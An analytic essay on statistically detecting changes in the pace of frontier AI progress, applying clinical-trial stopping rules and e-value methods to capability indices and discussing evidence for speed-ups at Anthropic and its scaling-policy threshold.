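Whitfill and colleagues forecast the effect using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its earlier pace until around 2028 and then more slowly. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that milestone later, so more of the progress toward it happens after compute growth slows.

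The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested the third step on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each in several sizes. A straight line on log scales with one shared slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. However, the gains levelled off somewhat at the top. If that levelling is real, slower compute growth would cause longer delays, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

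The projected dates are already outdated because they assume that horizons double every seven months. The later rate was closer to four months, and GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of roughly a working week in 2026. At that pace, a one-month horizon would arrive in 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute begins. The speed-up also weakens the model's assumption of steady growth. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That steady rate doesn't explain why horizons began to double faster, so something other than compute growth probably contributed.

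Better algorithms make the size of training runs a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This is consistent with the model, in which compute for experiments drives algorithmic progress, but it means that a forecaster should watch a company's total research compute, which is harder to observe from outside than its largest model.

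Whitfill and colleagues also assume in their model that research is limited by compute rather than labour. They explicitly exclude the possibility that AI systems could speed up research without much extra compute, which could let horizons keep growing at the same rate or faster while compute growth slowed.

Even an imperfect indicator can provide as much evidence as months of waiting. If news of cancelled data centres raises a forecaster's probability of a slowdown from 10% to 30%, that implies a likelihood ratio of about 4, the same as the Poisson model above gave for 150 days without a record. In November 2026, additions to capacity were still growing quickly, which was evidence against a slowdown.

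### Whether jumps give any warning

Some jumps have physical causes that outsiders could observe in advance. Todd suggests that Anthropic may have made an unusually large increase in training compute for Mythos. The model's price is about five times higher, which suggests that it is about five times larger. Such an increase makes future progress arrive earlier, but the company can't repeat it every few months. A very large new data centre could be an early sign of a jump followed by a return to the earlier rate of progress.

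A new training method can cause a jump in capability without any new data centers. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, so it would not change if the jump came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Companies also rarely publish loss figures.

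AI systems that make researchers more productive could cause a lasting speed-up in AI progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs and how companies divide their compute. If either figure changed sharply before new models came out, forecasters would have an early sign comparable to data centre construction. But these measures have only a short history, so nobody yet knows how early their warnings would come or how often they would be false.

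Most of the early evidence for a jump or speed-up is now inside AI companies. When METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain what it meant.

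## How repeated checking produces false alarms, and how clinical trials control them

The chance of a false alarm depends on how strict each test is and how often a forecaster tests for a change. A forecaster who runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate after every new model risks another false alarm each time. Medical researchers have the same problem because they check the data during a trial, so that they can stop early if a treatment clearly works or does harm. They have worked out rules for checking several times while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

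### How the errors add up

In 1969 the statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe set out to calculate what happens when researchers keep testing data as they accumulate. One of their questions was how likely a significant result becomes within the first 50 tests. For Gaussian data and equally spaced looks, each tested at the two-sided 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

| Looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
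|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% |

Clinical trials can control false alarms by using a stricter test at each look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that testing at the 1.07% significance level at each of ten looks brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to 5%.

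Each look includes all the earlier data, so successive looks partly repeat one another. Five such looks give a false alarm 14% of the time, compared with 23% for five independent tests. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* notes that the usual correction for multiple tests, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, is therefore stricter than necessary. Even with this overlap, someone who keeps testing at the 5% level forever will eventually declare a change, even if nothing ever changes.

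Watching several metrics raises the risk of a false alarm further. With three independent metrics and five looks at each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. Frontier metrics measure many of the same models, so their errors overlap and the true figure lies between 14%, the rate for a single metric, and 37%. Clinical trials that measure several outcomes have the same problem. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the international body that harmonises drug regulation (ICH), advises that corrections for several outcomes should also allow for the interim looks. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) does not list E20 among the guidelines made final that June. The FDA's final guidance, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, dates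 from 2019.

### How a group-sequential trial works

Most trials with early stopping use a group-sequential design, in which researchers analyse the data after each new group of patients:

1. Before the trial, they fix the maximum number of patients, the number of looks and a boundary for each look.
2. At each look, they divide the estimated treatment effect by its standard error. The result is z.
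3. If z is beyond the boundary, they stop and declare an effect. Otherwise they continue to the next look.
4. If z hasn't crossed a boundary by the last look, they conclude that the trial didn't show an effect.

Researchers measure a trial's progress by its information, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard error. The information fraction is the information so far divided by the total the full trial will provide. If every patient contributes equally, the fraction is 40% when 40% of the patients have results.

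The two best-known boundaries carry the names of the statisticians who proposed them. Pocock's is the same at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's starts very high and falls in proportion to the square root of the information. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives both formulas. For five equally spaced looks and a total false alarm rate of 5%, they produce these critical values for z:

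| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information fraction | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Pocock | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |

At the first look, O'Brien–Fleming requires a result that chance alone would produce about once in 200,000 trials. This strictness allows the threshold at the last look to be almost as lenient as the z = 1.96 required in a single test. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* puts that final threshold at about p = 0.04, compared with 0.016 for Pocock at every look. A trial that ends with z = 2.2 is therefore statistically significant under O'Brien–Fleming but not under Pocock.

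Pocock's boundary makes early stopping easier but needs a larger trial to keep the same power. With five looks and 90% power, the maximum number of patients rises by about 21% under Pocock and 3% under O'Brien–Fleming. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* compares the two in a redesign of one trial of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The trial would have needed 838 patients with Pocock-type boundaries and 702 with O'Brien–Fleming ones.

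### Spending the error at unplanned times

Committees can't always meet exactly when 40% of the information is in. The statisticians Lan and DeMets solved this by treating the permitted false alarm rate as a budget. Researchers choose in advance a function α*(t) that says how much of the 5% they may have used by the time the information fraction reaches t. It starts at zero and reaches 5% when t = 1. As *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* sets out, they then choose each look's boundary so that, if the treatment has no effect,

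P(first crossing at this look) = α*(t now) − α*(t at the previous look).

*An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* uses two common functions. One approximates Pocock's boundary:

α*(t) = α·ln(1 + (e − 1)·t).

The other approximates O'Brien and Fleming's:

α*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t) for α = 5%,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. Halfway through the trial, the Pocock-type function has spent 3.1 of the 5 percentage points and the O'Brien–Fleming-type function only 0.6.

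*Adaptive designs in critical care trials* notes that researchers using this method don't strictly need to fix the number or timing of looks in advance. A committee can add a look in the summer because its members are available then. However, the guarantee assumes that the timing doesn't depend on the results. If a committee calls an extra meeting because the latest data look promising, the false-positive rate can exceed 5%.

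### Benefit, harm and futility

Trials often require more evidence to stop for benefit than to stop for harm. E20 says that early stopping for efficacy typically requires "highly persuasive results" in both the size of the effect and the strength of the evidence. One reason is that a short trial reveals less about side effects, other outcomes and particular groups of patients.

The ethical case for stopping a trial also differs between harm and benefit. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* cites the Declaration of Helsinki, which requires physicians to stop a study when its risks outweigh its benefits. It finds no equally clear duty to stop when one treatment appears better, since a trial usually has to run to completion before its results change medical practice. In 1980 the statisticians David DeMets and James Ware proposed stopping rules that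 reflect this difference. The rules require strong evidence to declare a new treatment better, but let researchers stop on weaker evidence when it appears worse or no better.

Not every trial follows this pattern. The protocol in *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, a trial of ways to restart the heart, set a one-sided threshold of p < 0.0005 for stopping because of harm, stricter than many thresholds for benefit. In *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016) complain that protocols often leave such rules vague, and ask investigators to decide beforehand how much weight to give benefits and hazards.

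Researchers can also stop for futility, when a trial is unlikely to show a benefit even if it continues. A common measure is conditional power, the chance that the final result will be significant given the data so far. If the final test needs z above 1.96, then

conditional power = Φ( (z·√t + θ·(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t) ),

where θ is the value of z that the full trial would produce on average. Suppose a trial planned for 90% power, so that θ = 3.24, and halfway through z is only 0.5. If the planned effect is real, the trial still has a 51% chance of success. If the true effect equals the current estimate, the chance is 4%. So the decision to stop depends heavily on what the researchers assume about the data they don't have yet.

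A trial can have both a futility boundary and an efficacy boundary. *A randomized control trial to compare mortality*, which studied blood transfusions for cancer patients in Uganda, set them at 0.33 and 2.96 at half the information, and at 1.29 and 2.36 at three quarters. The gap narrows because the remaining data are less able to change the result. The choice of boundary can determine whether a trial stops. In the myeloma reanalysis, the observed effect at two thirds of the expected events was nearly the same under both designs, but the Pocock-type futility rule would have stopped the trial and the O'Brien–Fleming rule would not.

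Futility rules are either binding or non-binding. Some trials of a useless treatment would look bad halfway through and then reach significance by luck. A futility rule stops some of these, which lowers the false alarm rate. With a binding rule, researchers offset that reduction by making the efficacy boundary slightly easier to cross. If they ignore the rule and continue, the false alarm rate exceeds 5%. With a non-binding rule, they calculate the efficacy boundary as if they would never stop for futility, so they can ignore the rule without pushing the false alarm rate above 5%. E20 recommends non-binding rules because the decision to stop usually also involves safety and other evidence that isn't in the formula.

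### Applying the rules to a frontier metric

When a forecaster tracks a frontier metric, each new release or monthly review is a look at the data, and each new score corresponds to a patient's result. The treatment effect corresponds to the change in slope, and the information is how precisely the forecaster can estimate that change from the scores so far. Crossing an efficacy boundary means declaring that the pace has changed, and stopping for futility means dropping the suspicion that it has.

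Each patient in a trial usually adds the same amount of information, but when a trend's slope has changed, later scores add far more than early ones. Suppose a forecaster suspects that the ECI's slope fell just after the latest record and plans to test at each of the next seven records, which would take about a year. If the old trend line is known exactly, the information after each record and the error spent by then are as follows.

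| New record | Information fraction | Error spent, O'Brien–Fleming type | Error spent, Pocock type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | almost 0 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 3.6% | almost 0 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 10% | almost 0 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 21% | 0.002% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 39% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 65% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 7 | 100% | 5% | 5% |

More than half the year passes before the information fraction reaches a quarter. Unadjusted tests are also more likely to give a false alarm here than in a trial, because successive tests share less information when it grows this quickly. With seven unadjusted 5% tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be between 17%, the figure for equally spaced information, and 30%, the figure for independent tests.

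If the slope had halved, the Pocock-type rule would have a 78% chance of detecting it by the third record. The O'Brien–Fleming-type rule would reach 78% one record (53 days) later. A one-sided test done only at the third record would have a 95% chance of detecting it. These figures again assume that usable scores arrive at the usual rate.

Early alarms also exaggerate the change. E20 warns of this in clinical trials, which are more likely to stop early when the data happen to be extreme. If a one-sided 5% test has a 50% chance of detecting a change, the estimates that trigger an alarm average about 1.5 times the true change. A forecaster who has just declared a slowdown should therefore expect that the slope has fallen less than it appears to have.

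After researchers decide to stop a trial, more results usually arrive while staff are still checking the data. E20 calls for reporting the result both with and without these later results. The same practice would suit the ECI, since the benchmark results for the model that triggered an alarm are often incomplete on the day of the alarm.

### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

In a trial, researchers follow the treated and control groups over the same period and measure them in the same way, and randomisation makes the groups alike on average. A forecaster can compare frontier AI only with its own past, so a new task suite or a revised scoring method can look like a change of pace. Stopping boundaries don't protect against this mistake because they control only errors due to chance.

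The old trend is an estimate, and an error in it biases every later comparison in the same direction. With 13 ECI records before the suspected change, a single test at the 5% level that treats the fitted line as exact has a false alarm rate of 13% if run after three new records and 23% if run after seven. A test that allows for the uncertainty in the line brings the rate back to 5%, but reduces the power to detect a halving after three records from 95% to about 75%.

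A trial also has a planned end, which sets the denominator of the information fraction. The forecaster can create one by treating each year as a separate test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm over five years of unchanged progress would then be 23%. Extending a year's test when the result is close would raise that chance further. E20 notes that changing a trial's size according to its interim effect can more than double the false alarm rate if the analysis doesn't account for the change.

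Trials keep their interim results confidential because knowing them can change how doctors and patients behave. AI companies, however, can see the current record on a public index at any time. They can hold back a model that falls short or bring forward one that does well, so the timing of the checks depends on the results. Error spending doesn't account for this dependence. Favourable timing makes false alarms of a speed-up more likely and hides evidence of a slowdown.

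Many people also watch the same chart, each with a different start date, metric and threshold. Even if each kept to a 5% error rate, the public would mainly hear from those whose test had just raised an alarm.

### Tests that stay valid whenever the forecaster stops

Some newer methods don't need a planned end or a fixed schedule of looks. They use the e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. It is like the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the old trend at fair odds. If the old trend continues, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on.

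The likelihood ratio is the simplest e-value. The forecaster multiplies the ratios of successive records and declares a change if the product reaches 20. This keeps the total false alarm rate to at most 5%, even if the forecaster checks the data after every release, stops at any time or continues after a doubtful result.

This freedom reduces statistical power. For 90% power, a single planned test at the 5% level needs a squared signal of 8.6, while a likelihood ratio that must reach 20 needs about 16.4. Detecting a small lasting jump therefore takes 1.9 times as many records. Detecting a change of slope takes only about 24% longer, because the evidence for it grows with the cube of time. A halving of the ECI's slope would therefore take about 6.9 months to detect instead of 5.6.

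Those figures apply only if the forecaster bets on the right size of change. A forecaster who doesn't know the size can divide the initial dollar among bets on several sizes. With five equal bets, the right one starts with 20 cents and has to grow a hundredfold instead of twentyfold. That raises the evidence required by about half and lengthens the typical delay in detecting a change of slope by about 15%.

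The same approach works with several metrics. The average of two e-values is also an e-value, even if the metrics are strongly correlated, so a forecaster can average the e-values for the ECI and the time horizon without estimating how correlated their errors are. If only one metric shows the change, its e-value has to reach about 40 for the average to reach 20.

Confidence sequences apply this idea to estimates. An ordinary 95% interval is valid at one planned look, but a 95% confidence sequence contains the true value at every look at once with at least 95% probability. For Gaussian data with known scatter, one standard version extends on each side by

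√( (1 + ρ/n) × (2·ln 20 + ln(1 + n/ρ)) ) standard errors,

where n is the number of observations and ρ is a constant chosen in advance. The interval is narrowest when n is about eight times ρ, and then it extends 3.0 standard errors each way. That compares with 1.96 for a single look, 2.41 for Pocock's five looks and 2.56 for ten. Matching the width of an ordinary interval takes about 2.4 times as much data. If the forecaster ends up with ten times as much data as planned, the interval widens only slightly, to 3.2 standard errors.

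An e-value that starts on a fixed date has the same weakness as a CUSUM total without resets: after years of normal data, the gambler may have almost nothing left. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet at every observation. One kind of e-detector adds up the money from all the bets. After each observation, the new total M depends on the old one by the rule

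M(new) = L × (M(old) + 1),

where L is the likelihood ratio of the latest observation, or another e-value based on it. The 1 is the newly staked dollar. Keeping only the most successful bet instead of adding them all gives CUSUM when L is a likelihood ratio.

After n observations, the forecaster has staked n dollars at fair odds, so the total averages at most n dollars while the old trend holds. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches $35, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 35 observations, or about five years for the ECI.

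I tested the six ECI records from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro for the same 1.16-point drop as before, starting the first bet with GPT-5 Pro. After each record, the total was 3.9, 7.0, 4.5, 7.3, 3.8 and 0.7. Its peak, in February 2026, was about a fifth of the alarm level. The total peaked later than CUSUM, which peaked in November, because it also counts the bets that started later.

A guarantee about the average time between false alarms is weaker than one about the total chance of error. If false alarms come once every five years on average, the chance of one in any given year is about 18%. To reduce this to 5%, the forecaster would need to raise the threshold from 35 to about 135, so that false alarms come about 20 years apart on average.

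In theory, e-detectors don't require Gaussian noise. Shin and colleagues built them for data assumed only to stay within fixed limits, as benchmark scores do, and used basketball results as their running example. They also derived explicit upper limits on the average detection delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes how a mixture of such detectors handles changes of unknown size, and how the number needed depends on the threshold and on how much the old and new distributions differ. Fewer assumptions generally mean slower detection, because the bets must be fair under every distribution the forecaster hasn't ruled out.

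The odds also have to be fair under the true old trend. If the estimated slope is too high, bets on a slowdown make money even though the pace hasn't changed. A cautious forecaster can bet against the lowest plausible old slope, which for the ECI is about 12.9 points a year instead of 14.2. If the pace then halves to 7.1 points a year, it counts as a fall of 5.8 points instead of 7.1 and takes about 14% longer to detect.

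## How claims of a speed-up since 2024 have held up

Forecasters have made two large claims of a speed-up since 2024. The first is that the whole frontier began to advance about twice as fast during 2024, and two years of later records support it. The second is that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace again from late 2025. This claim rests on about one year of data, and much of the evidence for it is confidential.

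### A detector for doublings

Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data before applying it to historical data. They simulated model capabilities that rise in a straight line that suddenly steepens, while benchmark difficulties keep rising steadily. From these they generated benchmark scores, the only data a real forecaster would have. They then estimated capabilities from the scores and fitted two joined lines to the estimates for frontier models, letting the fit choose the breakpoint. They counted the speed-up as detected if the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeded a set threshold.

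The delay of two to three months mentioned earlier applies to a doubling that affects all models, at a moderate level of noise. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the speed-up made little difference, although by the formula for a change of slope, an eightfold speed-up should take about a quarter as long to detect as a doubling.

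Part of the explanation may be that the detector often gives false alarms. On artificial data with no speed-up, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if it caught every real doubling, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely with a doubling as without one. An alarm would then raise an initial 10% chance of a doubling to about 23%. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible speed-ups that need further study.

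They didn't simulate a slowdown. The same rule in reverse, with an alarm whenever the later slope is less than half the earlier one, would probably give even more false alarms. An error of only half the slope's true value is enough to make it look halved, while it takes an error of the full value to make it look doubled. If the earlier slope is known and the error in the later one is Gaussian, noise that produces a false doubling 14% of the time would produce a false halving 29% of the time.

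On real data, the detector found a break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 a year on the study's original scale, a factor of 1.95. Ho and colleagues had set the threshold for a speed-up at 2, so the increase narrowly failed to qualify under their own rule. A threshold of 2 is poorly suited to detecting doublings, because even a very precise estimate of a true doubling would fall below 2 half the time.

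Growth in the time horizon also sped up in 2024, but estimates of how much vary. Ho and colleagues cite METR's original paper, in which the doubling time fell from seven months to four, a 75% increase in the growth rate. Epoch AI dates the change to October 2024 and estimates an increase of only 40%.

### Which curve predicts best

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI asked which curve would have predicted later scores best. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. For each, it compared eight curves:

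- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line with at most one breakpoint, chosen by the fitting program
- a line with a slight logarithmic bend
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a finite date

Epoch AI tested the curves with expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on all later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It then removed observations to see whether the ranking changed, and treated any curve that ranked first in at least 5% of these trials as a serious contender.

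On three of the four metrics, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. But several curves that bend steadily upward did nearly as well on each metric, so it remains unclear whether the pace increased once or was still increasing. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, but that test had little statistical power.

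The study could have found a gradual speed-up but not a gradual slowdown. Epoch AI's quadratic, for example, was

y = a + bt + ct², with c ≥ 0.

None of the eight curves flattens gradually, as an S-curve or a damped trend does. The quadratic's c could not go below zero, so if a metric had been levelling off, the best quadratic fit would have been a straight line. The power law had to have an exponent above 1, and the exponential and the hyperbola also bend upward when fitted to a rising metric. The two kinds of broken line could bend downward, so they could have shown an abrupt slowdown. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up rather than staying steady, but much weaker evidence against a recent levelling off.

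### When the 2024 speed-up became clear

The jump in level was visible within three months of the first reasoning models' release. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored about 8 points above the ECI trend line for non-reasoning models, or four times the usual scatter around that line.

The steeper slope took longer to detect. By the standard-error formula given earlier, a forecaster needs about four records set by reasoning models to tell a slope of 14 points a year from one of 6 with 90% power. o3 set the fourth in April 2025, seven months after the first. This is a best case, because it assumes the forecaster already knew how much scatter to expect and had decided to fit a separate line to reasoning models.

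Ho and colleagues reported their factor of 1.95 for the ECI in December 2025, 20 months after the break they found, and Epoch AI's comparison of ECI curves followed four months later. The delay probably did little harm to forecasts at first. Ho and colleagues calculate that someone who extended the old line from September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the next year's models.

The faster pace has lasted. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 set new records between the April study and Epoch AI's September fit, and both were within 2 points of the reasoning line. Growth in the time horizon hasn't slowed either. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but in November 2026 the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months. The main remaining doubt is Lewis's objection that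 both scales may have a kink near the 2024 frontier, which more records on the same scales can't settle.

### One model and a fourfold slope

The claim about Anthropic began with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic measures its models on an internal version of the ECI, called the AECI, which uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. AECI scores aren't comparable with those on the public index. In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted two joined lines to the scores of its record-setting models and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models was used as the breakpoint.

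The range is wide because very little of the data comes after the breakpoint. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. In the second case, the later line depends almost entirely on one score, and an error of 1 point in that score changes the slope by about 6 points a year.

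The score was also uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. Anthropic warned that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker. To guard against false alarms, the company refitted the whole index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, and checked whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears.

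A model's distance from the earlier trend line is a steadier measure than the slope after the break. A line through Anthropic's eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days later and was 1.0 point above the line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was larger.

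Mythos Preview was less unusual when compared with models from all companies. Todd cites an outside estimate that it scored about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, when the trend line was at about 159.5 on the day of the announcement. Todd adds that this estimate was probably slightly too high, because Anthropic had anchored its own scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had been behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index, so some of the jump on Anthropic's chart may have been the company catching up.

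The jump has held up, but the fourfold increase in slope has not. At 67 points a year, Anthropic's score would have risen about 40 points between April and early November. Claude Fable 5.2's public score in November was about 13 points above the estimate for Mythos Preview, a rate of 22 points a year. The public and internal scales differ, but probably not by enough to explain the shortfall.

### Telling a jump from a new slope

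Todd considered four explanations for Mythos Preview:

1. The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up.
2. Anthropic had made the one-off increase in training compute described earlier.
3. Models were learning general skills for working as agents, which would keep paying off.
4. AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Later models should return to the old slope under the first two, but continue on a steeper one under the last two. Todd thought the first two more plausible, partly because AI assistance seemed too weak to have caused the jump. Greenblatt had estimated that AI assistance made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which Todd thought would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

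Later scores can distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting increase in the slope. After a one-off jump of 5.8 points, models stay about 5.8 points above the old line. If the slope has doubled instead, the gap widens by another 1.1 points a month, so the two predictions differ by nearly 7 points after six months. Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend. Other signs to watch were whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year and whether the price of computing kept rising.

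Opus 4.7 was weak evidence that progress in Anthropic's smaller models hadn't sped up, because it came too soon to reflect much help from Mythos Preview. Between April and the end of July, the only plausible new frontier point was the model Anthropic released in June in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 5, released in July, was not more capable overall than Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

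A slope ratio can also make a single jump look like a lasting speed-up. Suppose a company's score jumps by 5.8 points halfway through a year but otherwise keeps rising at 13.6 points a year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year has a slope of about 22 points a year, or 1.6 times the old pace, even though the pace is the same before and after the jump.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

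By November 2026 more evidence was available, including METR's assessment of Anthropic, which drew on internal training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

That interval rules out an unchanged pace but includes 1.6, the ratio that a single jump the size of Mythos Preview's could produce. The case for a lasting speed-up therefore depends on the models that followed, including some that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still reflect a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change of pace before or after; the unreleased models, however, don't fit that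 pattern.

The estimates have also risen, which is what a lasting speed-up should produce. Mowshowitz traces them from at least 1.5 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in late September, to about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model and 1.9 with the unreleased models. After a single jump, the ratio should fall as new models improve at the old rate. Few people at METR seem to have been looking for this result, and Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

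However, unreleased models can distort a trend. If a chart dates older models by their public release and newer ones by when the company first had them, the newest models appear too early and the slope rises even if the pace of progress is constant. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement. Six weeks of progress at the old pace is about 1.6 points, so the effect could be noticeable unless the analysis dates all models the same way.

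When METR included every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. Epoch AI's public scores are similar, with the seven ECI records from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Fable 5 in June 2026 rising at about 18 points a year, compared with 14 for the whole reasoning line. This is weak evidence, because GPT-5 Pro was unusually far below that line, and starting from a low score makes the rise look steeper. Even under ideal conditions, a speed-up of 1.4 would take more than six months to detect on the ECI. The evidence for a new speed-up is much stronger for Anthropic than for the frontier as a whole.

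Outsiders have even less evidence about what caused the acceleration. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of it. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions mentioned earlier included METR's reasons for attributing the current pace to AI. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further.

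### The dispute over the twofold threshold

The size and cause of the speed-up matter for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. In the version in force in April 2026, a model could cross this threshold either by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, for instance by roughly doubling its pace. Anthropic chose this level to catch the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

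Only acceleration caused by AI counts, and a company could also speed up by hiring more people or buying more computers, so Anthropic used the overall slope only as a first screen. It reasoned that if capabilities weren't accelerating, AI couldn't be accelerating them. That reasoning is safe only when the test has enough power to detect an acceleration, which it lacks in the first months after a change.

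In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It gave four reasons for thinking that the bend in its trend didn't reflect a doubling caused by AI:

- Staff who had made the key advances said they had done so without significant help from AI.
- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflected the work that produced it, so it couldn't show how much the model itself would speed up later research.
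- Staff reported a productivity gain of about fourfold, but research also needs compute, so overall progress would less than double.
- Early reports of major research contributions by the model had shrunk when Anthropic looked into them.

The first reason is the most direct, but Anthropic said it was also the one it could least substantiate in public. The third depends on a survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that the gain equaled having staff work four times as fast at everything. METR (2026) made a related criticism in May, finding that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion and that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing, and other problems.

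The productivity figures also mean little without an assumption about how much researchers' productivity affects the pace of overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling that pace would take a roughly fortyfold productivity uplift, about ten times what it had observed. Cotra estimates that about tenfold would be enough. If overall progress grows as a power of researchers' productivity, Anthropic's figure implies an exponent of about 0.19 and Cotra's about 0.3. Cotra adds that Anthropic's staff now informally report a twelvefold uplift, which would be enough for a doubling by Cotra's estimate but far too little by Anthropic's.

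By August Anthropic's position was closer to the twofold threshold. The company reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same risk report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

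METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra argues that Anthropic has crossed it. Cotra works at METR but wrote independently and hadn't seen the unredacted assessment. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

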